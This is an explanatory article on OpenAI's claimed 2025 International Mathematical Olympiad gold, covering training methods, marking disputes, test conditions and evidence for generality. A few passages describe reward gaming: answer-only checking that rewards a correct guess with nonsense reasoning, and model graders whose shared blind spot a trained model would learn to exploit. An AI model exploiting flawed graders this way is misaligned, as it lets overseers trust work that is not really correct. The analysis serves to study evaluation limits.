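# OpenAI's claims about its 2025 Mathematical Olympiad model and general reasoning

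## What OpenAI announced in July 2025

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced on the social network X that an unreleased language model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students, with 35 out of 42 points. OpenAI never publicly named the model (hereafter "the IMO model"). Wei's colleague Noam Brown and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also posted about it, and all three stressed that it worked in ordinary language, without tools, and with techniques they described as general-purpose. X shows threads only to people with an account, so Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, copied much of Wei's and Brown's threads to a public blog the same day.

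### The contest

The IMO has taken place every year but one since 1959. Each country may send six pre-university students. On each of two consecutive days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points and comes from algebra, combinatorics, geometry or number theory. The problems don't require calculus, but contestants must write complete proofs, often pages long.

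Problem 1 of the 2025 Olympiad gives an idea of the work. It concerns the points (a, b) where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1. These points form a triangle of dots with n dots along each side. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any of the triangle's three sides. Contestants had to find how many sunny lines there can be among n different lines that together cover every dot. Zero is easy, since n horizontal lines cover all the dots. The full answer is 0, 1 or 3 for every n from 3 upwards. A contestant may well guess that after trying a few small cases, but proving that no other number is possible is hard.

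The organisers set the medal boundaries after the marking so that about half the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. In 2025 the boundaries were 35, 28 and 19, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025). A score of 35 usually means five complete solutions out of six. The IMO's *Results* lists 72 gold medals among 630 contestants, about 11%, and no gold boundary as high since 2005. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that 26 students scored above 35, so the other 46 gold medallists scored exactly 35, the same as the IMO model.

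### Training a model to reason

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out long working before it answers, splitting a problem into steps, checking them, and changing course when one fails. Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, which Wei described in the interview with Scientific American as repeatedly rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad behaviour until the good behaviour becomes more likely.

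A person or a program has to judge which behaviour was good, and using a program takes the fewest resources. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program can mark them automatically. It can mark computer code by running tests. Researchers call this kind of training signal a verifiable reward, and they can apply it millions of times without a human reading anything. But the program checks only the final answer, so a model that guessed "0, 1 or 3" for the sunny lines problem would get the full reward even if its reasoning was nonsense.

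One way round this is to write proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. The proofs are then as easy to mark as AIME answers, but someone must first translate the problem into Lean, and people have written far less mathematics in Lean than in prose.

After training a model, a developer can also increase its test-time compute, the computing it uses while answering, by letting it write longer working or by running several lines of reasoning at once. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the core team, told Scientific American that the team scaled up test-time compute towards the end of the project, from minutes per problem to hours, and that the gains were surprising.

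### The three posts

Wei wrote in the thread that OpenAI had evaluated the model "under the same rules as human contestants", with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet access. The model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in natural language. It solved Problems 1 to 5 and produced no solution to Problem 6. Three former IMO medallists, rather than the contest's own markers, graded the proofs.

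Wei then gave two reasons for thinking the result important. The first was that IMO problems take even the best human solvers much longer than the questions on earlier tests of AI. The second was that nobody can mark a multi-page proof by comparing two numbers, so progress required "going beyond the RL [reinforcement learning] paradigm of clear-cut, verifiable rewards". Wei wrote that OpenAI had achieved the result through advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute, "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". Wei also posted the proofs online with an apology for their odd style, called the model experimental, and said OpenAI did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months.

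Brown's thread made the larger claims. Brown wrote that researchers had spent years building AIs for Go, poker, Diplomacy and the video game Dota that each mastered one narrow domain and did little else, "but this isn't an IMO-specific model". Brown described it as a reasoning language model with new experimental techniques that made such models "a lot better at hard-to-verify tasks", such as IMO proofs, which take experts hours to grade. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had thought for seconds and its research assistant Deep Research for minutes, while the new model thought for hours. It also used its thinking more efficiently, and Brown saw a lot of room to improve both duration and efficiency. The techniques were so recent that the result surprised many people inside OpenAI. Brown also wrote, "I think we're close to AI substantially contributing to scientific discovery."

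People began arguing over the phrase "hard-to-verify" within hours. In *openai claims imo gold medal* (2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that proofs are a poor example, since anyone can in principle translate them into a formal language and have a computer check them. Another replied that Brown meant only that a prose proof is substantially harder to check than a number. This more modest reading fits Brown's comparison with AIME, but it is also a weaker claim. Mathematicians who read a proof carefully nearly always end up agreeing about it, which is not true of people who read a business plan or a poem. Wei made much the same point to Scientific American when explaining why mathematics is a good proving ground.

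Altman wrote that OpenAI had reached gold level "with a general-purpose reasoning system" and that this was "an LLM doing math and not a specific formal math system", part of the company's main push towards general intelligence. Altman distinguished the system from GPT-5, the flagship model OpenAI was about to release. Altman said readers would love GPT-5, but that a model with IMO gold ability would not follow "for many months", a slightly longer wait than Wei's "several". Hsu later confirmed to Scientific American that the new work was not in GPT-5 and that OpenAI hoped to build it into future models.

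### The formal systems of 2024

TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* took Altman's contrast with "a specific formal math system" as a reference to AlphaGeometry, a geometry program from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In 2024, DeepMind had entered AlphaGeometry's successor along with a second system, AlphaProof, and together they came within a point of gold.

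Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains how AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 worked. AlphaProof learned to prove statements in Lean. A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean. A second network then searched through possible proof steps to prove or disprove each statement. The network was rewarded whenever Lean accepted a proof, and it went on to harder problems. The learning method came from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry, and paired a language model with an engine that deduces facts about a figure using fixed rules.

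People translated the six problems from the 2024 contest into formal language by hand. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five students solved. It kept training on variations of the contest problems that it generated while working on them. Some solutions took up to three days, while students had nine hours for all six problems. AlphaProof did not solve either of the two combinatorics problems. Together the systems scored 28 points, one below the gold threshold of 29.

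The IMO model scored only seven points more than the systems of a year earlier. The difference OpenAI wanted people to notice was that its model reads and writes prose. AlphaProof's proofs could be checked perfectly in Lean, but it could learn only what its makers could state in Lean. Prose has no such check, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the scientific paper about AlphaProof, notes that the reasoning of language models has been difficult to verify. If OpenAI had found a way to train a model well without a perfect check, the same method might work for tasks that nobody can formalise, which is why the word "general" appears so often in the posts.

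The contrast with DeepMind was out of date almost at once. On 21 July, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced that DeepMind had also scored 35 points on the 2025 problems, also using a language model that worked in prose within the contest's time limit. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that Google, unlike OpenAI, had entered officially and had its result certified by the IMO.

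### What people had expected

Wei recalled in the thread that Jacob Steinhardt, Wei's doctoral adviser, had asked in 2021 for a forecast of AI progress in mathematics by July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems with short answers, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. The best score at the time was 6.9%. It passed 50% in June 2022, so the forecast had proved too low long before the IMO model existed.

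*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records a disagreement over whether an AI built before the contest would win gold, under contest time limits, at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put the chance below 8%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, put it above 16%. Christiano gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually Problem 6.

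Christiano also proposed in advance how much the outcome should count. Yudkowsky had given a gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold would count as one "bit" of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, doubling the weight that an observer should put on Yudkowsky's forecasts relative to Christiano's. No gold would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, about an eighth of a bit. Commenters thought even one bit was too much because neither forecaster had spent much time on the question, and Christiano largely accepted that. According to a later comment under the post, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement. Neither OpenAI's model nor DeepMind's solved Problem 6, so Christiano's doubts about the hardest problem held up better than the doubts about gold.

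Like Christiano, other forecasters had considered the July 2025 outcome unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that in 2022, people with strong forecasting records gave it a 2.3% chance and experts in the field gave it 8.6%.

By the summer of 2025, forecasters gave AI a substantial chance of winning a gold medal. The odds on one prediction market had been near 85% earlier and were near 40% just before Wei's post, according to commenters in *openai claims imo gold medal*. The analyst Greg Burnham had given AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold that year, almost entirely because the exam might include little hard combinatorics. Burnham had not expected a language model to be able to write the proofs in prose so soon. The forecasts from 2021 and 2022 mostly did not distinguish between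 the two kinds of system, so they show that the medal came early but are little help in judging whether OpenAI's method was remarkable.

### Five claims in one announcement

The posts ran together several claims that could be true or false independently of one another.

1. The IMO model's proofs deserve 35 points out of 42. OpenAI published the proofs, so any competent mathematician can check this without knowing how the model works.

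2. OpenAI did not specialise the model for the contest. This concerns the training, which the proofs cannot reveal. A model drilled on nothing but olympiad problems might have written the same five solutions.

3. The new techniques work on hard-to-verify tasks. Prose proofs are one such task, and a fairly friendly one. A method might owe its success to the fact that proofs are either right or wrong, and do nothing for an essay or a legal brief, even if OpenAI never aimed it at the IMO.

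4. The techniques will reach products that people can use. Wei and Altman implied this when they spoke of a release some months away. A technique can work in the laboratory and still prove too slow or too expensive to sell, and a later product can do well at mathematics for quite different reasons.

5. AI is close to contributing substantially to scientific research. This was Brown's forecast, and it does not depend on the IMO model at all. Another company's system could make it come true, and a perfectly genuine gold medal could turn out to have little to do with research.

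## How far the score can be trusted, and what it measured

The IMO model scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. If a marker had taken one point off any of the five proofs, the result would have been silver, so it matters a good deal who marked them and how.

### Who marked the proofs

OpenAI's three markers read each proof independently, and Wei wrote that the scores became final only once all three agreed. According to Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, the markers worked blind. Edwards also wrote that OpenAI planned to publish the proofs and its grading rubric, which lists what each point is for. The mathematicians who later discussed the proofs do not mention a rubric.

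The contest's own marking procedure is more elaborate. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and helped to mark Problem 3 in 2025, describes it in his blog post *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025). Before the exam, the markers, called coordinators, try the problem themselves and write a scheme setting out what each kind of partial progress is worth. After the exam, the coordinators and the national team leaders read the students' scripts separately, then meet to agree on a score. The leaders argue for their students, and the coordinators keep the marks consistent. The schemes stay internal. The 2025 scheme for Problem 3 was so strict that Chen several times had to call over the problem captain to confirm this to a leader.

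According to TechRepublic, Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's rival entry, objected that nobody could verify OpenAI's claim to a gold medal because the company had not followed the official marking guidelines. Luong had an obvious interest, but Joseph Myers, a coordinator at the 2025 contest, had made much the same point in late June, before any company had a result to defend. In *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion on a forum for users of Lean, Myers wrote that a proper comparison with students needed the same unpublished marking schemes, and that companies wanting such a comparison should already have been asking the organisers to lend them coordinators.

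The missing marking scheme matters only if one of the five proofs has a gap, because a complete and correct proof earns seven points under any sensible scheme. None of the mathematicians who wrote about reading the proofs reported a gap, though these were informal readings rather than a review by referees. Davis and Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, were scathing about the hype but called all five answers correct. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found no logical gaps. One reader worked through Problems 1, 4 and 5 in the comments on *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, a post by another marker, and thought all three would probably get full marks, although the answer to Problem 4 went in circles for a long time.

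A marker might still have taken off points because the proofs are so hard to follow. One participant in the discussion that Jiang started found them unreadable and worried that the score depended on how charitable the marker was. In *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025), a discussion on the same forum, Alex Meiburg reported that some readers praised the terse style as efficient, while others said they would take points off a student for it. Meiburg preferred it to the usual fault in language models' proofs, where a phrase like "by a standard result" covers an invalid step.

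Davis and Marcus judged three of OpenAI's five answers significantly worse than DeepMind's. On Problem 2, a geometry problem, DeepMind's model gave the kind of classical argument the problem's setters must have had in mind. OpenAI's model translated the whole figure into equations and worked through more than 300 lines of algebra. Davis and Marcus still did not think OpenAI should lose any points for style, since IMO markers accept many roughly written solutions from students.

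DeepMind did have IMO coordinators mark its entry. Luong and Lockhart say the coordinators used the same criteria as for students, and quote the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the 35 points and calling the solutions clear and precise. But some coordinators were uneasy about the word "official". One wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of individual markers is not the same as going through channels that all the officials endorse. Two coordinators described employees of unnamed AI companies carrying laptops around at the celebrations after the closing ceremony and asking for marks on the spot. In DeepMind's case, Dolinar's public confirmation outweighs these complaints, though its scripts may not have gone through everything that a student's script does.

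The certificate also covers only DeepMind's answers. The company's announcement ends with a note that the IMO did not check the system or process behind them. Dolinar said in the contest's closing statement that the IMO could not verify how much computing the companies used, whether people had helped, or whether the results could be reproduced. DeepMind's 35 points rest on better marking than OpenAI's, but the public had only each company's word for how its model earned them.

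### The test conditions

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who also won IMO gold as a student, took up this problem in a series of posts on the social network Mastodon. He imagined a team leader who changes the format of the contest. The leader might give students several days per problem, or put them in a machine that speeds up time so that they live through months in four and a half hours. The leader might reword the questions, allow textbooks and the internet, or steer students away from unpromising approaches. All six students might work on one problem together and share their dead ends. They might each write a solution and let the leader submit only the best. If none of the solutions was any good, the team might withdraw without anyone knowing it had taken part.

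In each case the students would still have produced every solution themselves, but a team that could not always win bronze under normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these. Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between a model and a student, without a controlled test that the competing companies had not chosen themselves. Tao also declined to comment on any self-reported result whose developers had not disclosed their method before the competition. Davis and Marcus took this as a refusal to acknowledge OpenAI's achievement, but Tao added that the remarks were not specific to any single result.

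The exam conditions that Wei described rule out several of Tao's changes, such as extra days, reworded questions and internet access. But a time limit means little without a limit on computing, and OpenAI did not say how much it used. It did use parallel compute, which is a bit like letting the team work together. The mathematician Emily Riehl objected to a related practice in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, in which a model writes many solutions and submits the one it rates highest. Riehl wrote that students who could pool their work like that would probably score higher too.

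Edwards reported that OpenAI's team had not originally planned to enter and decided to try the problems after seeing promising results in testing. If the model had solved only two problems, OpenAI could have withdrawn without telling anyone, whereas the IMO publishes the marks of even those students who score zero. The announcement is therefore good evidence that a model could reach this score once, but poor evidence of how often the same model would do it again.

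Extra computing makes the comparison with students unfair, but it is no reason to discount the result when judging what AI can do, since a company can also run many copies in parallel on real work. And most high-school students would make no progress on an IMO problem even with a week and five friends to help.

If researchers had read a hundred of the model's proofs and picked the best, some of the mathematical judgement would have been theirs. For this reason, Myers and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had insisted before the contest that an AI company should not choose among its model's attempts. Epoch AI wrote that each company's model had only one submission per problem. As of July 2025, OpenAI had published no protocol that would let an outsider confirm this.

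Memorised answers are much less of a worry, because the IMO's problems were new and organisers of such contests vet them for originality. By contrast, *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests models on newly released competitions, found strong signs that leading models had been trained on the 2024 AIME problems, which were widely available online.

### The dispute over timing

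Edwards reported that Harmonic, another AI company that tried the 2025 problems, said the IMO board had asked it and the other participating companies to hold their results until 28 July. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July. Brown replied that OpenAI had not been working with the IMO, and that the one organiser Brown spoke to beforehand, a board member, had asked only that it wait until after the closing ceremony. Brown said OpenAI did so. Edwards also reported a coordinator's claim that the announcement came before the ceremony, but Myers complained only that it came before the closing party.

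Press reports quoted a coordinator calling the announcement "rude and inappropriate". Those words appear in Myers's post in the discussion that Jiang started, which passed on the general sense of the jury and coordinators with the agreement of the IMO's secretary general. Myers said they wanted companies to wait at least a week so that attention stayed on the students. This doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct, but it helps explain why OpenAI had to find its own markers.

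### What the problems tested

Even if the 35 was marked perfectly, its significance depends on how hard the problems were. Epoch AI examined their difficulty using Chen's MOHS ratings, which run from 5 for an easy olympiad problem to 50 for an exceptionally hard one.

| Problem | Subject | MOHS rating | Epoch AI's view of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | A single insight cracks it |
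| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A grind |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious approach works |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Straightforward, with many cases |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach works |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Needs creativity and abstraction |

An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 paper had five that were easy or medium and one that was extremely hard. Since 2000, only one other year has had five problems with a difficulty rating of 25 or below, and only two other problems have been rated 50, as the hardest 2025 problem was. The experience of Chen, a marker, fits these ratings. Chen normally feels lucky to solve the last problem of either day in four and a half hours, but wrote a full solution to Problem 3 within an hour.

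Problem 3 concerns functions f from the positive whole numbers to themselves such that f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such f and every n. The answer is 4. Most of the solution in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025) consists of picking values for a and b and seeing what follows. For example, setting both equal to n shows that f(n) divides n^n. A harder step shows that f(r) = 1 for every odd prime r, unless f(n) = n for all n.

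The IMO model took the same route. It then proved that no odd prime divides f(n). Suppose that some odd prime r does. Setting a = n and b = r in the condition shows that f(n) divides r^n − f(r)^f(n), which equals r^n − 1 because f(r) = 1. Since r divides f(n), it must also divide r^n − 1. This is impossible, because r divides r^n, so r^n − 1 is one less than a multiple of r. Therefore f(n) must be a power of 2.

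Chen does this in one line. The model's version, which Epoch AI quotes, is longer and reads like rough notes ("difference -1 mod r, impossible. So cannot. So indeed"). It also includes the unneeded remark that r divides n. The logic is sound, but the step is routine, so a strict marker would look harder at the claim it relies on, that f(r) = 1 for every odd prime r. Chen recalled on the vEnhance blog that some students had proved this only for large primes, and only under an extra assumption, which would leave out small primes such as 3.

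Problem 1, the sunny lines problem, does contain an idea. Chen's solution counts the 3(n − 1) dots around the edge of the triangle. A line that doesn't run along a side can hit at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n, which isn't enough when n is 4 or more. One of the lines must therefore run along a side. That line isn't sunny, so removing it leaves a smaller triangle with the same number of sunny lines, and repeating this reduces every case to n = 3, which is easy to check by hand. Chen states the reduction in a sentence. Epoch AI noticed that OpenAI's and DeepMind's models both needed paragraphs of algebra for it, and suspected that the models lacked the spatial intuition to see that removing a side leaves a similar triangle.

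Problem 6 was much harder. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112. The obvious arrangement, which leaves the diagonal uncovered, takes 4,048 tiles, 2,024 on each side. A full solution requires finding a much cleverer arrangement and proving that no other uses fewer tiles. Chen's notes of 20 July had full solutions to the other five problems but only the answer to this one, with the construction and the proof "to be added". According to Davis and Marcus, only six of the 630 contestants solved it completely. Chen thought that even finding the arrangement was beyond the models of the time, though AI systems achieved perfect scores at the 2026 IMO.

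The 2025 paper therefore had no problems in the difficulty range where a new ability would have shown up. Epoch AI pointed out that a version of DeepMind's Gemini had already solved a problem rated 30 from the 2025 US olympiad, and that AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. Solving five problems rated 25 or below did not even show that language models had caught up with AlphaProof. The gap between 28 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025 is also a poor measure of progress, because the mix of problems varies so much from year to year.

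The public models of July 2025 did far worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported that when MathArena gave them the same six problems, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 13 points out of 42, below the 19 needed for bronze. For each of four attempts at a problem, a model wrote 32 solutions and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament, and human markers graded only the winner. Even with this selection, the proofs contained logical errors, missing steps and invented theorems. Balunovic and colleagues still put the best public models at slightly under 40% in a version of their paper released after GPT-5.

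Epoch AI thought the gap was mostly in reliability. In the best of its four attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved Problem 3 and come fairly close on Problems 4 and 5, and Yichen Huang and Lin Yang soon reported that it could solve all five problems with a scaffold and no extra training. OpenAI's and DeepMind's models got all five right with one submission each. Reliability seems a fair explanation for Problems 3, 4 and 5, but a less convincing one for Problem 1, the easiest for humans, which none of the public models solved in MathArena's test. MOHS ratings measure how hard problems are for people, which may differ from how hard they are for models. Epoch AI guessed that the newer models simply needed more thinking time to work through the geometry.

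Greater reliability would still be worth having. A model that can judge its own prose proofs as strictly as a mathematician would, and submit five without a gap, might be able to do something similar in other fields where people can recognize good work. The IMO model gave no answer to Problem 6 rather than a confident wrong one, which also suggests that it can judge its own work.

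## What "general-purpose" meant, and the evidence for it

Altman, Wei and Brown each meant something different by "general-purpose". Whether the IMO model's skill with proofs would carry over to other fields depends on which meaning OpenAI intended.

Altman meant that the system was a language model, not a formal prover like AlphaProof. The published proofs support this, since they are in rough English. But a language model can still be a specialist. NVIDIA entered the 2026 Olympiad with a system that worked entirely in prose, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls two of the system's three models "specialists" because they had further training on mathematical proofs.

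Wei was describing the methods, which he said were not "narrow" or "task-specific". A general method can still produce a narrow model. DeepMind used one learning method to train AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network couldn't play Go.

Brown said the model itself was not specific to the IMO. OpenAI went further in a statement to Edwards: "This wasn't a system built for math." If so, the same model should do well at tasks that have little to do with olympiads.

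### What OpenAI disclosed

The fullest account of the project is Sequoia Capital's podcast interview with Wei, Hsu and Brown, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Wei said the ideas had started to come together about six months earlier and the final push for the IMO took about two months. The core team of three relied on colleagues' work on the underlying model, reinforcement learning and running models at scale. Brown said the project was mostly Wei's and that many colleagues doubted it until the model began to improve on hard-to-verify tasks.

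Hsu told Scientific American that two abilities had contributed a lot: working on hard problems for a long time while making steady progress, and "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers". The remark about grading is the closest the team came to explaining the training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, Terence Tao had named grading as the obstacle a month before the contest, saying of olympiad proofs, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." OpenAI presumably automated at least some of the grading, but it did not explain how.

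Brown also said on the podcast that the team had scaled up parallel compute and that this had "a multi-agent component". In a multi-agent system, several copies of a model work on a problem and share or compare their results. Brown declined to go into detail, but said OpenAI had already used all of these techniques in other systems or planned to. Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that there was "no evaluation harness" (much the same thing as a scaffold). The two statements are compatible if OpenAI runs its models in parallel in the same way for other tasks and wrote nothing extra for the IMO.

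It is harder to tell how much the team prepared the model for the contest. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a commentary, quotes Tworek as saying "we did very little IMO-specific work, we just keep training general models". It also quotes Brown on why OpenAI had, about two months earlier, turned down an invitation to a Lean version of the contest. Brown wrote that OpenAI had been working on general reasoning in natural language, which had involved "collecting, curating, and training on high-quality math data", and that this would go into future models too.

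Tworek and Brown can both be right. OpenAI trains all its main models on mathematics, along with code and much else, and better mathematical data isn't specific to one contest. But neither revealed how much of the data consisted of olympiad problems with full proofs, which would prepare a model for the IMO very well whatever its purpose. It is also unclear what "very little" meant. Wei belonged to a team called MathGen and described the preparation to Scientific American as "a mad dash". Two months' work by three people is very little by OpenAI's standards but a serious effort to prepare for one exam. The Decoder reported that OpenAI claimed not to have trained the model specifically on IMO tasks, which goes further than what Tworek or Brown said.

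DeepMind disclosed more than OpenAI about its methods. It said that it had trained its model with reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, given it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. Brown said that OpenAI's model used no retrieval, meaning that it could not look up documents, such as past solutions, during the exam. It could still have been trained on a library of solutions beforehand, and Brown did not mention whether its instructions included hints. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* considered OpenAI's achievement probably the more meaningful because of its claims to generality, but this comparison favours the company that disclosed less.

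### Would success with proofs carry over?

Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on LessWrong, developed the objection that a computer can in principle check any proof, so training might simply teach a model to do something like formal checking internally. That would raise its olympiad score without helping with tasks that have no agreed standard. AlphaProof had already shown that a system can solve many olympiad problems without being generally intelligent.

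Ruthenis also asked what OpenAI meant by saying that its methods were not task-specific. If OpenAI had trained the model only on other subjects and the ability to write proofs had emerged, that would be striking evidence of generality. Ruthenis doubted this and assumed that OpenAI had trained the model on proofs. In that case, the gold medal is equally consistent with a method that works in every field and one that works only for proofs.

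Even on the more modest reading of "hard-to-verify", the result would be real progress, since OpenAI's models had long been far better at problems with numerical answers than at proofs. But the commenter who defended that reading had no strong view on whether the method would work for other tasks on which experts can agree after a few hours. Another commenter thought OpenAI's claims would be more reasonable if it had made little use of formal verification in training. Wei's explanation on the podcast is consistent with such limited use. He said the team chose prose mathematics because it shares some difficulties with a very broad set of other tasks, and that people can reason informally about much more of the world than they can formalise.

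The replies convincingly explain what Brown meant, but they don't answer Ruthenis's point about the evidence. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has made a similar argument about AI in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* reports his view that reinforcement learning works efficiently only on tasks with a clear way of checking the result. For other tasks, he thinks developers have to train the model to imitate human examples or hope that it generalises.

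Much therefore depends on how OpenAI graded the proofs during training. Commenters on LessWrong shared an unconfirmed press report about a "universal verifier", a language model that researches various sources to check another model's answers. They took this to be the technique behind the IMO result, and one found it "kind of underwhelming".

If it is right, the method is general in Wei's sense, since a language model can grade an essay as easily as a proof, though it might not grade the essay well. NVIDIA's system shows how this kind of training can help and where it goes wrong. Moshkov and colleagues took 9,597 proof problems that their model could already solve some of the time, and rewarded the model when another model approved its proof. The trained model improved quickly on a separate set of 133 problems, but a language model graded those proofs too.

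At the 2026 IMO, the official markers gave the full system 30 points, one more than it needed for gold. The system's own verifiers had estimated about 32, as did a separate panel of models that graded the proofs. All of the difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of models gave too much credit to proofs that earned only one point each. Moshkov and colleagues concluded that the models shared a blind spot, which the team could discover only because human markers knew what a correct proof required. If a model were trained to write business plans, there might be nobody to correct the grader, and the model would learn to repeat any mistakes the grader rewarded.

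### Evidence from other contests

In July 2025, the only work outsiders had seen from the IMO model was on six mathematics problems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of OpenAI, wrote that people assumed the model was far more general than DeepMind's 2024 systems, "yet we have not yet seen any direct evidence of that".

Tworek offered some indirect evidence when he said, according to The Decoder, that the same reinforcement learning system had produced the IMO model and two other OpenAI results that week. One was ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. The other was a program that wrote code for nearly ten hours and came second in a contest run by the Japanese company AtCoder. But ChatGPT agent used an earlier version of the system and an older base model, so its abilities don't show what Wei's new technique added. Wei also said on the podcast that in internal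 tests the model did even better on problems from the Putnam, a contest for North American university students, than on IMO problems. The Putnam requires more knowledge and allows less time per problem, but it also tests only mathematics.

Better evidence came later that summer from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reported that OpenAI's entry beat all but five of the 330 human contestants under the same limits of five hours and 50 submissions. An ensemble of several models wrote solutions, and another model and a simple rule chose which ones to submit. Brown said that the best model in the ensemble was the IMO model, which OpenAI had not modified. A year earlier, OpenAI had used a model heavily tuned for programming and a much more elaborate scaffold, and finished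 in the 49th percentile.

This supports Brown's claim that the model was not built only for the IMO, since a specialist in olympiad proofs would not have been OpenAI's best programmer. It is weaker evidence for the new technique, because OpenAI had been training its models on code for years, and the IMO model could have learned programming in the ordinary way, from verifiable rewards. OpenAI also gave no separate score for the IMO model, so its contribution to the ensemble's result is unknown.

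In September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where the best human team solved 11. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, who said that GPT-5 had solved 11 of the problems and that "an experimental reasoning model" had solved the twelfth, on the ninth submission. The experimental model also chose which solutions to submit. Rohaninejad did not say whether it was the IMO model. Even if it was, the result is weak evidence that the new techniques are general-purpose, because GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems and Hsu had said that it did not use those techniques.

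OpenAI later told Willison that its models could run code during the ICPC, and so test programs before submitting them. At both contests, a computer judged the submissions by running them. This kind of judging provides the clear-cut, verifiable rewards that Wei said the IMO work had gone beyond. The two results show that OpenAI's general models were good at more than one kind of contest, but they are not evidence of how well the models handle essays, legal advice or other work that can't be tested automatically.

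### Gold with public models

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, extended their result with Gemini 2.5 Pro to two other public models, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Their scaffold works as follows:

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions to value rigour over reaching an answer.
2. It reviews and improves its own draft. Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens (pieces of words) of thinking at a time and nearly always ran out on the first draft, so this step gave it a second allowance.
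3. The same model, now with a marker's instructions, checks every step and lists the critical errors and the gaps in justification.
4. The model can review this list and delete mistaken complaints, and then it corrects the solution.
5. The checking and correcting repeat until the solution passes five checks in a row or the scaffold rejects it.

In MathArena's test, Gemini had scored 31.6% of the points, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. With the scaffold, each solved five of the six problems. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Huang and Yang ran the procedure as many times as it took to get a correct solution, while MathArena averaged over four attempts. GPT-5 was also released after the contest, so its training data might have included the solutions.

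The first version of the work also gave Gemini hints to use induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2. Huang and Yang later removed the hints and still got correct solutions, but needed more computation. This suggests that general hints like those DeepMind gave its model mostly save time.

MathArena's test is more convincing because Huang and Yang didn't run it. MathArena applied their published code to a new mathematics contest for university students. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 contestants. With the scaffold, it scored 94.5%, enough for third place.

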